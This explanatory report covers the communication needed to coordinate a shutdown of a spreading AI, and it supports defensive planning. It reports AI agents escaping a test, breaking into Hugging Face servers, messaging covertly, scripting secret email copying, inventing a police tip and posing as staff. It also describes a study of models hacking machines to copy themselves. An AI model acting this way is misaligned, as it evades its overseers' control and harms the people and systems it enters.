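# Communication channels in a coordinated shutdown of a spreading AI

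## What a coordinated shutdown of a spreading AI means

In a coordinated shutdown, several organisations stop computers, networks or power supplies under a common plan, so that an AI system running in many places cannot carry on in one place after people have stopped it in another. Nobody has attempted one against an AI. Communication is a problem because no one person controls all the equipment. A technician in a data centre, an engineer at a network company and an official in a ministry would each control a part, and they may never have spoken to each other. The plan would have to specify who tells whom to switch off what, and over which channel.

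The systems in question are mostly large language models that work as agents, which means they have tools to run commands, open web pages and log in to other machines. Such a model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and the software that runs the file on powerful chips. A program can copy the weights to a second suitable computer and start them there, creating a second working model that keeps running when the first is switched off.

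### Loss of control, spread and containment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other bodies use less strict definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people hand over control gradually. A United Nations scientific panel's definition applies once humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. An agent that escapes a test for two days could meet the panel's definition but fall well short of the report's if its owner regained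 control at modest cost. The report's stricter definition is the useful one here, because an AI that its owner can simply switch off doesn't need a coordinated shutdown.

A spreading AI is a system that runs copies of itself, or of its agents, on computers its operators did not authorise. An AI can spread without people losing control of it, since a company might find and delete every unauthorised copy within the hour. People might also lose control of an AI that never left its own data centre, for instance because too much had come to depend on it. Coordinated shutdown becomes relevant when an AI has spread and people have lost control of it.

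Containment means stopping an AI from spreading or acting further, whether or not anyone removes it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes it as an attack on the things an AI needs to run: data centres, networks and electricity, and in the longer term factories and robots. According to the paper, a contained AI may survive in a dormant state. Removing it is a separate, later job, and if responders lift containment before finishing that job, they face the original problem again. Responders would therefore need to reach each other during the shutdown and for as long as the machines stay off, because they would also have to agree on when it is safe to switch anything back on.

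### Three cases, by who has to talk to whom

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how disruptive they are: measures confined to a single facility, restrictions on groups of data centres and on networks, and the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. Sorting them by who must talk to whom gives roughly the same classes.

**One developer stops its own servers.** OpenAI changed its procedures after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a monitoring system now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also wants shutdown procedures that work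 without human involvement. This is among the easiest cases for communication because the people involved share an employer, a rota and a chat system. The weakness is that the chat system may be on the same network as the agent.

**Several cloud and network companies act together.** If copies are running on rented or hijacked machines, the developer has to ask other firms for help. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report from November 2026, describes a proposal by California's government to prepare for this. Developers would have to draw up containment protocols with their cloud providers, covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would test the protocols regularly. The state could issue a binding stop order if a developer could not or would not act against a grave danger.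 The proposal's drafters concede that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

The people in this case are strangers to one another and sometimes competitors. A night-shift engineer at a hosting company might get a call from someone who claims to work for an AI developer and wants a paying customer cut off at once. The number of people involved may also grow with very little warning. Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that an incident too big for one data centre would stop at two or three. If he is right, responders would go from working with a handful of colleagues to working with a long list of outside organisations, with no intermediate stage in which to practise.

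**Governments order wide disconnection of networks or power.** *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off an escaped AI's electricity. Unless the firms acted voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting grid power would also be an unreliable last resort, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. As well as ordering the electricity company to cut the power, somebody must therefore reach the people at the site who can stop the generators.

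This third case involves judges, ministers, grid operators and site staff, as well as everyone who would lose service and need to know why. Gruetzemacher reserves the widest shutdowns for the most extreme emergencies, with authorisation at the highest political level, because the damage to medical, food and water supplies could affect billions of people. Many of the officials involved would start with little knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two tabletop exercises that included elements of a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that these exercises confirmed a gap in knowledge and perception about the consequences. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident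 should trigger an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have since proposed warning levels numbered 0 to 5, but a warning level does not specify who should disconnect what.

### How things stood in December 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly accessed computers without permission. In the best-documented incident, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out, communicated with each other through unauthorised channels and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that models from Anthropic and Google also entered real companies' systems after testers misconfigured the boundaries of their evaluations.

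Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts such events as significant losses of control. He told an audience in November that OpenAI had lost a large part of its computing infrastructure to the escaped agents, according to Hindustan Times. The events do not meet the stricter definition. As of early December 2026, no one has publicly reported an AI that spread beyond its developers' ability to stop it.

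When faults hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's opinion that a superintelligence might have caused them, although he also said he was 98 per cent certain that the faults were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK lists more ordinary causes, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

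The most direct test of whether an AI could spread, as distinct from whether one has, is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the security laboratory Palisade Research. The researchers gave agents a set of vulnerable computers on a network. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to extract login credentials, and then install and start a copy of a model on the machine. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts. Anthropic's Claude models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, and the earlier Opus 4 in 6 per cent. Each new copy could attack a further machine. The Decoder reported in *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* that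 the chain in one run passed through Canada, the United States, Finland and India, so responders would have to contact people in four jurisdictions.

The conditions favoured the agents because the target computers had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find vulnerable computers with strong enough chips by itself. Palisade's simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but it assumes an endless supply of such targets, and the researchers offer the figure only as an upper limit. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed older evidence from 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they had on it conflicted. They judged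 loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not an estimate of probability.

Bengio and colleagues noted in February that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Palisade's result removes that reassurance, because an agent that breaks into a machine doesn't have to pass identity checks. But nobody has shown an AI keeping copies of itself running on well-defended machines while people try to find and delete them, which is the situation a coordinated shutdown is meant for.

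### Why people disagree about the need for one

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those of July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, expects a smaller shock this year or next, perhaps a temporary blackout of power or financial systems from which people would recover, according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a five per cent chance of the worst case should make the matter a security priority.

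Some experts surveyed by Bengio and colleagues consider the scenario remote, either because they think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A data executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that the incidents of 2026 were failures of configuration and network monitoring, which no emergency shutdown power would have prevented. He would rather firms were able to revoke one agent's access without affecting anything else, since a broad shutdown could do more harm than the agent. The British government rejected a proposed "kill switch" amendment, arguing that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them abroad.

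Others take the danger seriously but doubt that a shutdown would work. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Fox News that emergency overrides can help at several layers, but that AI may run on computers outside American jurisdiction or outside anyone's supervision. Household devices would be even harder to reach, because no cloud company could switch them off. In October, researchers at Anthropic warned that small models might soon form worms, programs that spread by themselves, across insecure home electronics, though current models are too unreliable to do this (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own*, 2026).

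The point about configuration is a good one for prevention but less relevant to response, because a configuration error is also a likely way for a serious spread to begin. Organisations can prepare lines of communication without accepting Amodei's timetable. They also need to reach each other during ordinary cyberattacks and network failures, so the preparation has some value even if a spreading AI never appears.

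### The channels, and how they fail

Most of the people in all three cases would try to use ordinary channels, meaning the public phone, text, mobile data, email and chat services that organisations use every day. An out-of-band channel is a means of communication that does not rely on the systems that have failed or may be compromised. Whether a channel is out of band therefore depends on what has gone wrong. An employee's private mobile phone is out of band if an intruder has entered the company's email, but not if the mobile network has failed. Staff would then need a radio, a satellite phone or someone to deliver messages by car.

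A channel can fail responders because it is down, because it is overheard, or because it carries false messages.

An outage is the easiest channel failure to notice, and it can happen without an attacker. The aviation agency's trouble in November, for example, came from a router installation. The remedy is a second line that does not depend on the part that failed.

If an AI eavesdrops on a channel, every message still arrives, so the people using it won't be alerted by missing messages. The breach of Hugging Face exposed credentials for the company's internal messaging platform, where staff would probably discuss an intruder. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. An AI with that kind of access could learn which machines people planned to switch off and in what order.

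False messages can do harm even when the channel carrying them works perfectly. Tribune Online lists a case from July in which an Anthropic model invented a homicide tip and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. In October, agents in another company's experiment probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI and posed as staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. In a shutdown, a forged order could disconnect a healthy network, and a forged all-clear could bring an infected one back. The defence is authentication, which checks that a message comes from the person it names and that nobody has altered it.

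These remedies can conflict. A team that switches from a failed encrypted chat service to an open radio channel can communicate again, but anyone with a receiver can listen, and the team can't tell who is speaking from an unfamiliar voice.

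## Who would have to be reached, and how long it would take

Each step in shutting down a spreading AI involves a different conversation. People have to notice the problem, check it, decide what to do and tell the right site before a technician there can switch off a machine. The technician then has to report back, or nobody else will know whether the shutdown worked.

| Step | Who speaks to whom | What they have to settle |
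|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitoring system or an outside victim alerts the developer's on-call staff | Whether something is wrong |
| Verification | The developer's engineers compare records with victims and hosting companies | Whether an AI is responsible, whose it is and where it is running |
| Decision | Engineers brief executives and, in the widest case, regulators and ministers | What to stop, and who has the authority |
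| Order | The decision-maker contacts cloud, network and power companies | Which machines, when and for how long |
| Execution | Company managers instruct technicians and warn customers | How to stop the machines without wider damage |
| Confirmation | Technicians report back to whoever gave the order | What is off, and what nobody could reach |

The steps would overlap in practice. A hosting company might disconnect a hijacked machine on its own authority while the developer was still working out whose AI was on it.

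Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory. They also want developers, national AI safety institutes and government departments to coordinate better across sectors and borders. Because these recommendations are for types of organisation, somebody would still have to list the posts, deputies and telephone numbers, and establish who can give orders to whom. They also note that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders, so a shutdown plan built on that arrangement needs the first warning to come from the company whose model has gone wrong.

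### Nine days at Hugging Face and OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a well-dated example of the early steps, and the victim gave the first public warning. OpenAI's agents attacked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the discovery of its agents' role to 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

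On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using a software server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The server failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. The managers in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

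After Hugging Face's disclosure, each company held part of the explanation. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert came in at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents took full control of one of OpenAI's underlying servers. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. When the two teams compared their evidence, they saw that they were probably investigating the same incident.

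While investigating the attack, Hugging Face's team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but the models' safety filters blocked the parts that contained attack code, The Record reports. The team had to switch to a model it could run itself. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

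OpenAI took longer still to confirm that everything had stopped. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. They then found one more saved version in light use, and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI was searching its own computers, with full access and help from outside specialists. A coordinator who had to rely on reports from hundreds of unfamiliar companies would find it harder to confirm that nothing was still running.

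Both companies have since tried to speed up the first step. The attack began on a Saturday, and serious alerts at Hugging Face now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. Staff then have the 30 minutes described earlier to rule out a false alarm, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. OpenAI also plans to define who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

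OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff responded to the alert on 27 June and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. An earlier alert would not have changed that decision unless the people answering it also had a clear rule about when to stop.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

There is no real case of governments deciding on such a shutdown, so the evidence comes from tabletop exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which the American research organisation RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials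 and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attacker was unknown. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through digital systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

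The players' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but against a rogue AI they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so they looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Agreeing on such measures beforehand could save time in a real emergency, since officials could order them before investigators had finished.

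All four groups wanted to shut down infected equipment but questioned whether the government could. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take the riskiest ones offline without shutting down everything. For a list of infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list covers whole sectors of the economy, so a technician could not use it as a shutdown order. The players also saw that they would need help from the companies that make, sell and run the equipment, some of them abroad. Some players doubted that a remote shutdown would work on a compromised machine and suggested building physical switches into the equipment.

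Every group recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Participants in only one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and that they would need a secure channel to coordinate anything. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

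All four groups also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. An American official would still need to know whom to call, although the Chinese government has recognised this type of emergency. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents next to earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

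Planners can't learn from the exercise how long any of this would take. Nobody had to find a phone number, wait for an answer or persuade a company's lawyers, and the scenario skipped the week in which investigators identified the cause. The players all took government roles, so no group had to deal with a cloud company that refused to cooperate. Two thirds of the players were analysts, and Smith and colleagues describe their findings as an initial view. Three groups did not raise the problem of compromised communications, but they had only two hours to cover a global crisis, so this is weak evidence that real officials would overlook it.

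### Finding the machines

The players' lack of a list is partly a technical problem. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out that responders must first find the hardware running a rogue AI. They consider the shutdown itself relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they warn that finding the copies could be effectively impossible, and they are unsure that anyone could shut it down at all.

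One suggested method is to trace the AI through its IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. An address usually leads first to a network or hosting company, which then has to look up the customer. Each trace adds at least one more organisation to contact, and somebody there has to be awake and willing to help.

A coordinator could identify some of the sites to call before an emergency. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to recording where manufacturers and distributors send AI chips, and these records would provide a first list. They give chips that can verify their location remotely a low rating, which they use for technology that has no working prototype. Neither method would help much with an AI small enough to run on ordinary home computers.

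### Notices that went to the wrong address

Even a good contact list can go out of date within days. On 18 September 2025, a fault at Optus, an Australian phone company, caused more than 600 emergency calls to fail over 13 hours. The BBC's *Telecoms company sent emails to wrong addresses during deadly outage* links the outage to three deaths. Optus emailed the federal communications department at 14:45 and again seven minutes later, but used an address the department had replaced the week before.

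iTnews' *Optus used wrong email address to inform gov of Triple Zero outage* describes the old mailbox as "unmonitored", but the evidence for that is incomplete. Officials told a Senate hearing that it was redundant, and they could not say whether it forwarded messages to the new address. In practice nobody noticed the emails for more than a day. The department heard about the outage from the telecoms regulator at 3.30pm on 19 September, and staff found the emails only when they searched the department's mailboxes afterwards.

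The department had created the new address on 27 August and told phone companies about it on 11 September. Optus replied the next day that it had updated its system, and it sent 272 other notices to the correct address. Using the correct address would not have solved the whole problem, because Optus reported in the second email that the fault was fixed and had affected only ten calls.

Optus also had to notify Telstra, the company that answers Australia's emergency calls. Two text messages arrived at about 2.20pm, one second apart, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. In the first, Optus warned of a problem that might have begun at 3am, and in the second it said the problem was fixed. At 3.17pm Optus rang to say that an email would follow. Telstra's staff replied that they had not received one, and Optus turned out to have mistyped the address.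 When the email finally arrived, it gave a repair time that was a day in the future. Telstra later told a parliamentary inquiry that it first learned of the incident from Optus's televised press conference.

Optus staff believed the fault was minor and already over, so the case is poor evidence of how people would behave in an obvious emergency. It is more useful as evidence about contact lists, because it shows that an organisation can test a current address hundreds of times without learning that one of its procedures still uses the old one. The phone call to Telstra uncovered the mistyped address within minutes because someone there could reply, whereas the department's old mailbox gave Optus no sign that anything was wrong.

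In March 2025, before the outage, Australia's government set up the Triple Zero Custodian to coordinate the country's emergency-call system, but the Custodian's legal powers began only on 31 October, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025). On 20 October the Custodian held a simulation with 130 participants from across the system. Staff now log every outage notice and escalate it based on its scale, and mobile companies have a protocol for notifying the department, according to its *Triple Zero Custodian* (2026). An AI shutdown would need the same kind of log, but it would have to cover companies in many industries and countries, which do not answer to one regulator.

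### Legal deadlines for reporting

California, New York and the European Union now require AI developers to report certain incidents. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, objects that "reporting is not response", since the United States has no federal plan for what should happen once an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

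- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

California's 24-hour rule is the quickest of these, but a spreading AI that had not yet put anyone in physical danger might not trigger it. The EU code covers that case better because it treats self-copying as a reportable breach, but its five-day deadline is far too long for an emergency. All the deadlines also start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI discovered its agents' role a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so even an instant report to a regulator would have come too late to stop it. The deadlines may help governments learn from incidents, but a coordinated shutdown would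 need a separate, much faster channel.

### A worked example: phoning 1,110 sites

If someone has decided on the shutdown and has a complete, correct list of sites, the remaining delay is the time it takes to tell everyone. A common method is a call tree, in which each person called then calls several others. All the numbers in the example below are assumed for illustration.

A coordinator phones ten sites, one after another. Each of those phones ten more, and each of these phones another ten, so the order reaches 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sites. If every call lasts five minutes, the first site on the third level gets the order after 15 minutes. The last gets it after 150 minutes, because the message waits behind nine other calls at each of the three levels.

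Some calls will fail, and people who never receive the order can't pass it on. If each call succeeds with probability *p*, the order reaches a site on the third level with probability *p*³, because three calls in a row have to succeed. The expected number of sites reached is therefore 10*p* + 100*p*² + 1,000*p*³.

| Level | Sites | First and last call end after | Sites reached if *p* = 0.9 | Sites reached if *p* = 0.99 |
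|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 and 50 minutes | 9 | 9.9 |
| Second | 100 | 10 and 100 minutes | 81 | 98 |
| Third | 1,000 | 15 and 150 minutes | 729 | 970 |
| Total | 1,110 | | 819 | 1,078 |

If nine calls in ten succeed, about 291 sites never receive the order. The early calls matter most, because one failed call by the coordinator cuts off 111 sites. The chance that all ten of the coordinator's calls succeed is only about 35 per cent. Retrying each failed call once would raise the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent if the second attempt were independent of the first, but the extra calls would take time.

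Meanwhile, the AI may be copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every 30 minutes, a deliberately severe assumption, it would grow 32-fold in 150 minutes. Growth would be slower even at the upper limit from Palisade's simulation, 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Starting from a single copy, that is one doubling about every 53 minutes, or roughly sevenfold growth in 150 minutes. The shutdown would also slow growth as sites went offline, but new copies could start on machines whose owners were not on the list when the calls began.

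A different tree could be faster. If everyone who had heard the order kept making calls until it had reached all 1,110 sites, the number of informed people would double every five minutes and the process would take 55 minutes. The AI would grow less than fourfold in that time, even if it doubled every 30 minutes. But some messages would pass through as many as 11 calls, and if each call had a success rate of 0.9 and nobody made second attempts, the order would reach only about 60 per cent of the sites. People would also have more chances to garble it.

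Five minutes is optimistic for a call that asks a stranger to switch off a data centre. In the original tree, if each person took 30 minutes to check the order before acting on it or passing it on, the last site would act after four hours, enough time for eight doublings, or 256-fold growth. Deciding to shut the AI down could take even longer than passing on the order. Five and a half hours passed between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop the evaluation. In that time, 11 doublings would turn one copy into about 2,000.

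The calculation also assumes that each call fails independently of the others. If hundreds of sites use the same phone company and its network goes down, whole branches of the tree fail together, and calling again does not help.

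## What phones, texts and mobile networks depend on

A call between two mobile phones travels by radio only at its two ends. In between, it passes through cables, computers and databases that belong to one or more phone companies, and all of this equipment needs electricity.

### From one phone to another

Suppose a coordinator at an AI developer rings a technician at a data centre on his mobile.

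1. Her phone sends a request by radio to a nearby mast. The mast needs mains electricity or a backup supply.
2. The mast forwards the request to her carrier's core network, the central computers that handle calls and data for a whole region or country. This step needs a link between the two, usually a fibre-optic cable.
3. The core checks her details in a subscriber database, which records who each customer is, which services the customer may use and roughly where the phone is. Without the database, the core can't tell a customer from a stranger.
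4. Routers, the computers that direct traffic, send the call to the technician's carrier. They need up-to-date routing information, a kind of map of where to send data for each address.
5. His carrier looks him up in its own database, finds the group of masts his phone last reported to, and signals the phone from there. Those masts need power and cables too.

If both people use the same carrier, the call never leaves that company's network, but then one failure can cut off both of them.

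The carrier stores a text in a message centre, a computer that then tries to deliver it. If the technician's phone is off when the coordinator sends the text, it can still arrive later. A call only works if both phones and everything between them are working at the same time.

### Why most calls now travel as data

Older mobile networks (2G and 3G) could reserve a path through the network for each call. Their successor, 4G, carries only data, so the phone splits speech into small packets, labels each one with a destination and sends them under the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules that computers also use for web pages and email. Carriers save money by running one network for everything, and many have closed their older networks to reuse the radio frequencies. Most calls now travel as data because less and less of the remaining equipment can carry them any other way.

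Mobile voice and data can fail together. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review of a Canadian outage, found that Rogers's 4G core depended completely on its IP network. During the outage, some emergency calls got through on 2G and 3G when the IP network briefly came back. A carrier that had closed its 2G and 3G networks would not have had this partial fallback.

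Landlines are changing in a similar way. A traditional line is a pair of copper wires, and the telephone exchange sends enough current down them to run a simple corded phone. The phone works during a power cut in the building, as long as the exchange has power. Fibre carries no current, and the replacement phone plugs into an internet router, so it stops working when the router does.

Ofcom (2025), Britain's communications regulator, requires phone companies to offer a remedy, such as a battery, to customers who depend on a landline to reach the emergency services. The remedy must work for at least an hour in a power cut, and in November 2024 the main companies promised to go beyond that minimum. An hour is long enough to call an ambulance, but a coordinated shutdown could take much longer. Ofcom also expects the move away from copper landlines to make some people more reliant on mobile networks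 during power cuts (*Resilience guidance and mobile RAN power back up*). An office that keeps a landline as its second channel should therefore check whether the line still runs on copper.

Chat and video-meeting tools need an internet connection, the provider's servers, which are often in a cloud company's data centre, and a login service that checks who the user is. Many organisations use one login for email, chat, meetings and shared files. If it fails, staff may lose all four, including any shared list of phone numbers. But a tool hosted elsewhere can keep working after a failure at the office. During the Canadian outage, a few of the carrier's employees who had another company's internet service could still log in to a cloud-based customer system and post an automatic reply to business clients.

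### Congestion

A phone company doesn't build enough capacity for all its customers to talk at once, because they almost never do. Engineers plan for a busy but normal hour and accept that a small share of calls will fail in it. They can estimate that share with a standard formula called Erlang B. If a link has room for *N* calls at a time, and callers would on average fill *A* places if there were no limit, the chance that a new call finds no room is:

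*B* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) ÷ (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ/*N*!)

If a phone link has room for 100 calls and average demand is 84, about one call in 100 fails. If five times as many people try to ring, demand rises to 420 and about 76 per cent of calls fail. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula behind them assumes that people who fail to connect give up. In reality they redial, which adds to the load.

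If only 24 per cent of calls succeeded and nobody tried again, the coordinator's call tree would reach only about 22 of its 1,110 sites. Some officials and essential staff have priority calling, which moves their calls ahead of other people's, but many people in a call tree that includes hosting companies and foreign data centres would not have it.

A text may get through when calls do not because it is small and can be delivered late. A standard text holds up to 160 characters, far less data than a few seconds of speech. If the network is too busy to carry it, the message centre stores it and tries again. But texts still depend on a working core network. At the Canadian carrier, the same part of the core handled voice and texts, and both depended on the IP network that had failed.

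Carriers do not guarantee that a text will be delivered. It can arrive hours late or out of order, and the message centre deletes it if delivery keeps failing for too long. Some services offer delivery receipts, but these show only that the text reached a phone, not that anyone read it. In a shutdown, a delayed order to disconnect might arrive after the order to reconnect, and a technician could take it for a new instruction. Including the time sent and an expiry time in each text would reduce that risk.

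### Four large failures

Official inquiries have examined several failures in which the people making repairs also lost their means of communication. The Canadian regulator commissioned a review by Xona Partners, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated a failure at AT&T. Portugal's regulator, Anacom, reported on the effects of the Iberian blackout, and the consulting firm PwC reviewed a cyberattack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE).

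| Case | Cause | Duration | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, Canada, 8 July 2022 | Staff deleted a filter while upgrading the core network | 26 hours | More than 12 million customers |
| AT&T Mobility, United States, 22 February 2024 | An employee installed misconfigured equipment | At least 12 hours | All users, with more than 125 million registered devices |
| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | The electricity grid collapsed | From late morning into the night in Portugal | Phone users across mainland Portugal and Spain, to varying degrees |
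| HSE, Ireland, 14 May 2021 | Criminals encrypted computers, and the HSE switched off the rest | More than four months until recovery was nearly complete | An organisation with about 130,000 staff |

### Engineers cut off by their own network

Rogers ran its mobile, landline and internet services over a single core. Staff deleted a filter that had limited how much routing information reached the core routers, and the excess information crashed them within minutes. The deletion was part of the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade that Rogers had rated as high risk. Because the earlier phases had gone well, the company's risk algorithm reduced the rating to low, and staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory.

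Engineers usually repair distant routers through a separate management network. At Rogers, that network ran over the same core that had failed, so engineers lost access to the equipment they had to fix. They also lost touch with each other, because most of them relied on Rogers for their phones and home internet. The first staff reached the operations centre about two hours after the failure. Nearly five hours in, the company began sending out SIM cards from rival carriers so that staff at remote sites could talk to the crisis team. Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they could not read the failed routers' error logs and partly because they had made several changes that night.

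An hour and a quarter after the outage began, Rogers' chief technology officer warned his counterparts at two rivals, Bell and Telus, of possible cyberattacks. He did not yet know that Rogers staff had caused the outage. The companies that carry Canada's 911 emergency calls did not hear from Rogers for almost four hours. The operator of the national alert system learned of the outage from the media and had to initiate contact with Rogers.

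Many Rogers customers could not reach 911 even though other carriers were working normally. The Rogers masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another carrier. Taking out the SIM card could have helped, but Rogers did not tell customers this.

Xona Partners does not consider the shared core a design flaw, since many large carriers make the same trade-off between cost and resilience. But with a shared core, someone who has a mobile and a landline from the same company may effectively have only one channel. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its incident teams backup communications from other providers.

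### A two-hour repair and a twelve-hour outage

According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), AT&T installed equipment at 2:42am without the peer review its own rules required. The outage began three minutes later. An error spread to other equipment and triggered an automatic "protect mode", which disconnected every device to contain the fault. Engineers removed the equipment that caused the outage in about two hours, but restoring service took much longer.

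When engineers removed the faulty equipment, millions of phones tried to register with the network at once, and the registration systems could not keep up. Registrations returned to normal only at 12:30pm, and some calls kept failing after that. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to emergency call centres. Rogers had handled reconnection better, because its engineers had learned from an outage in 2021 to let phones back on gradually. Anyone who plans to disconnect a mobile network during a shutdown would need to allow for the same surge when reconnecting it.

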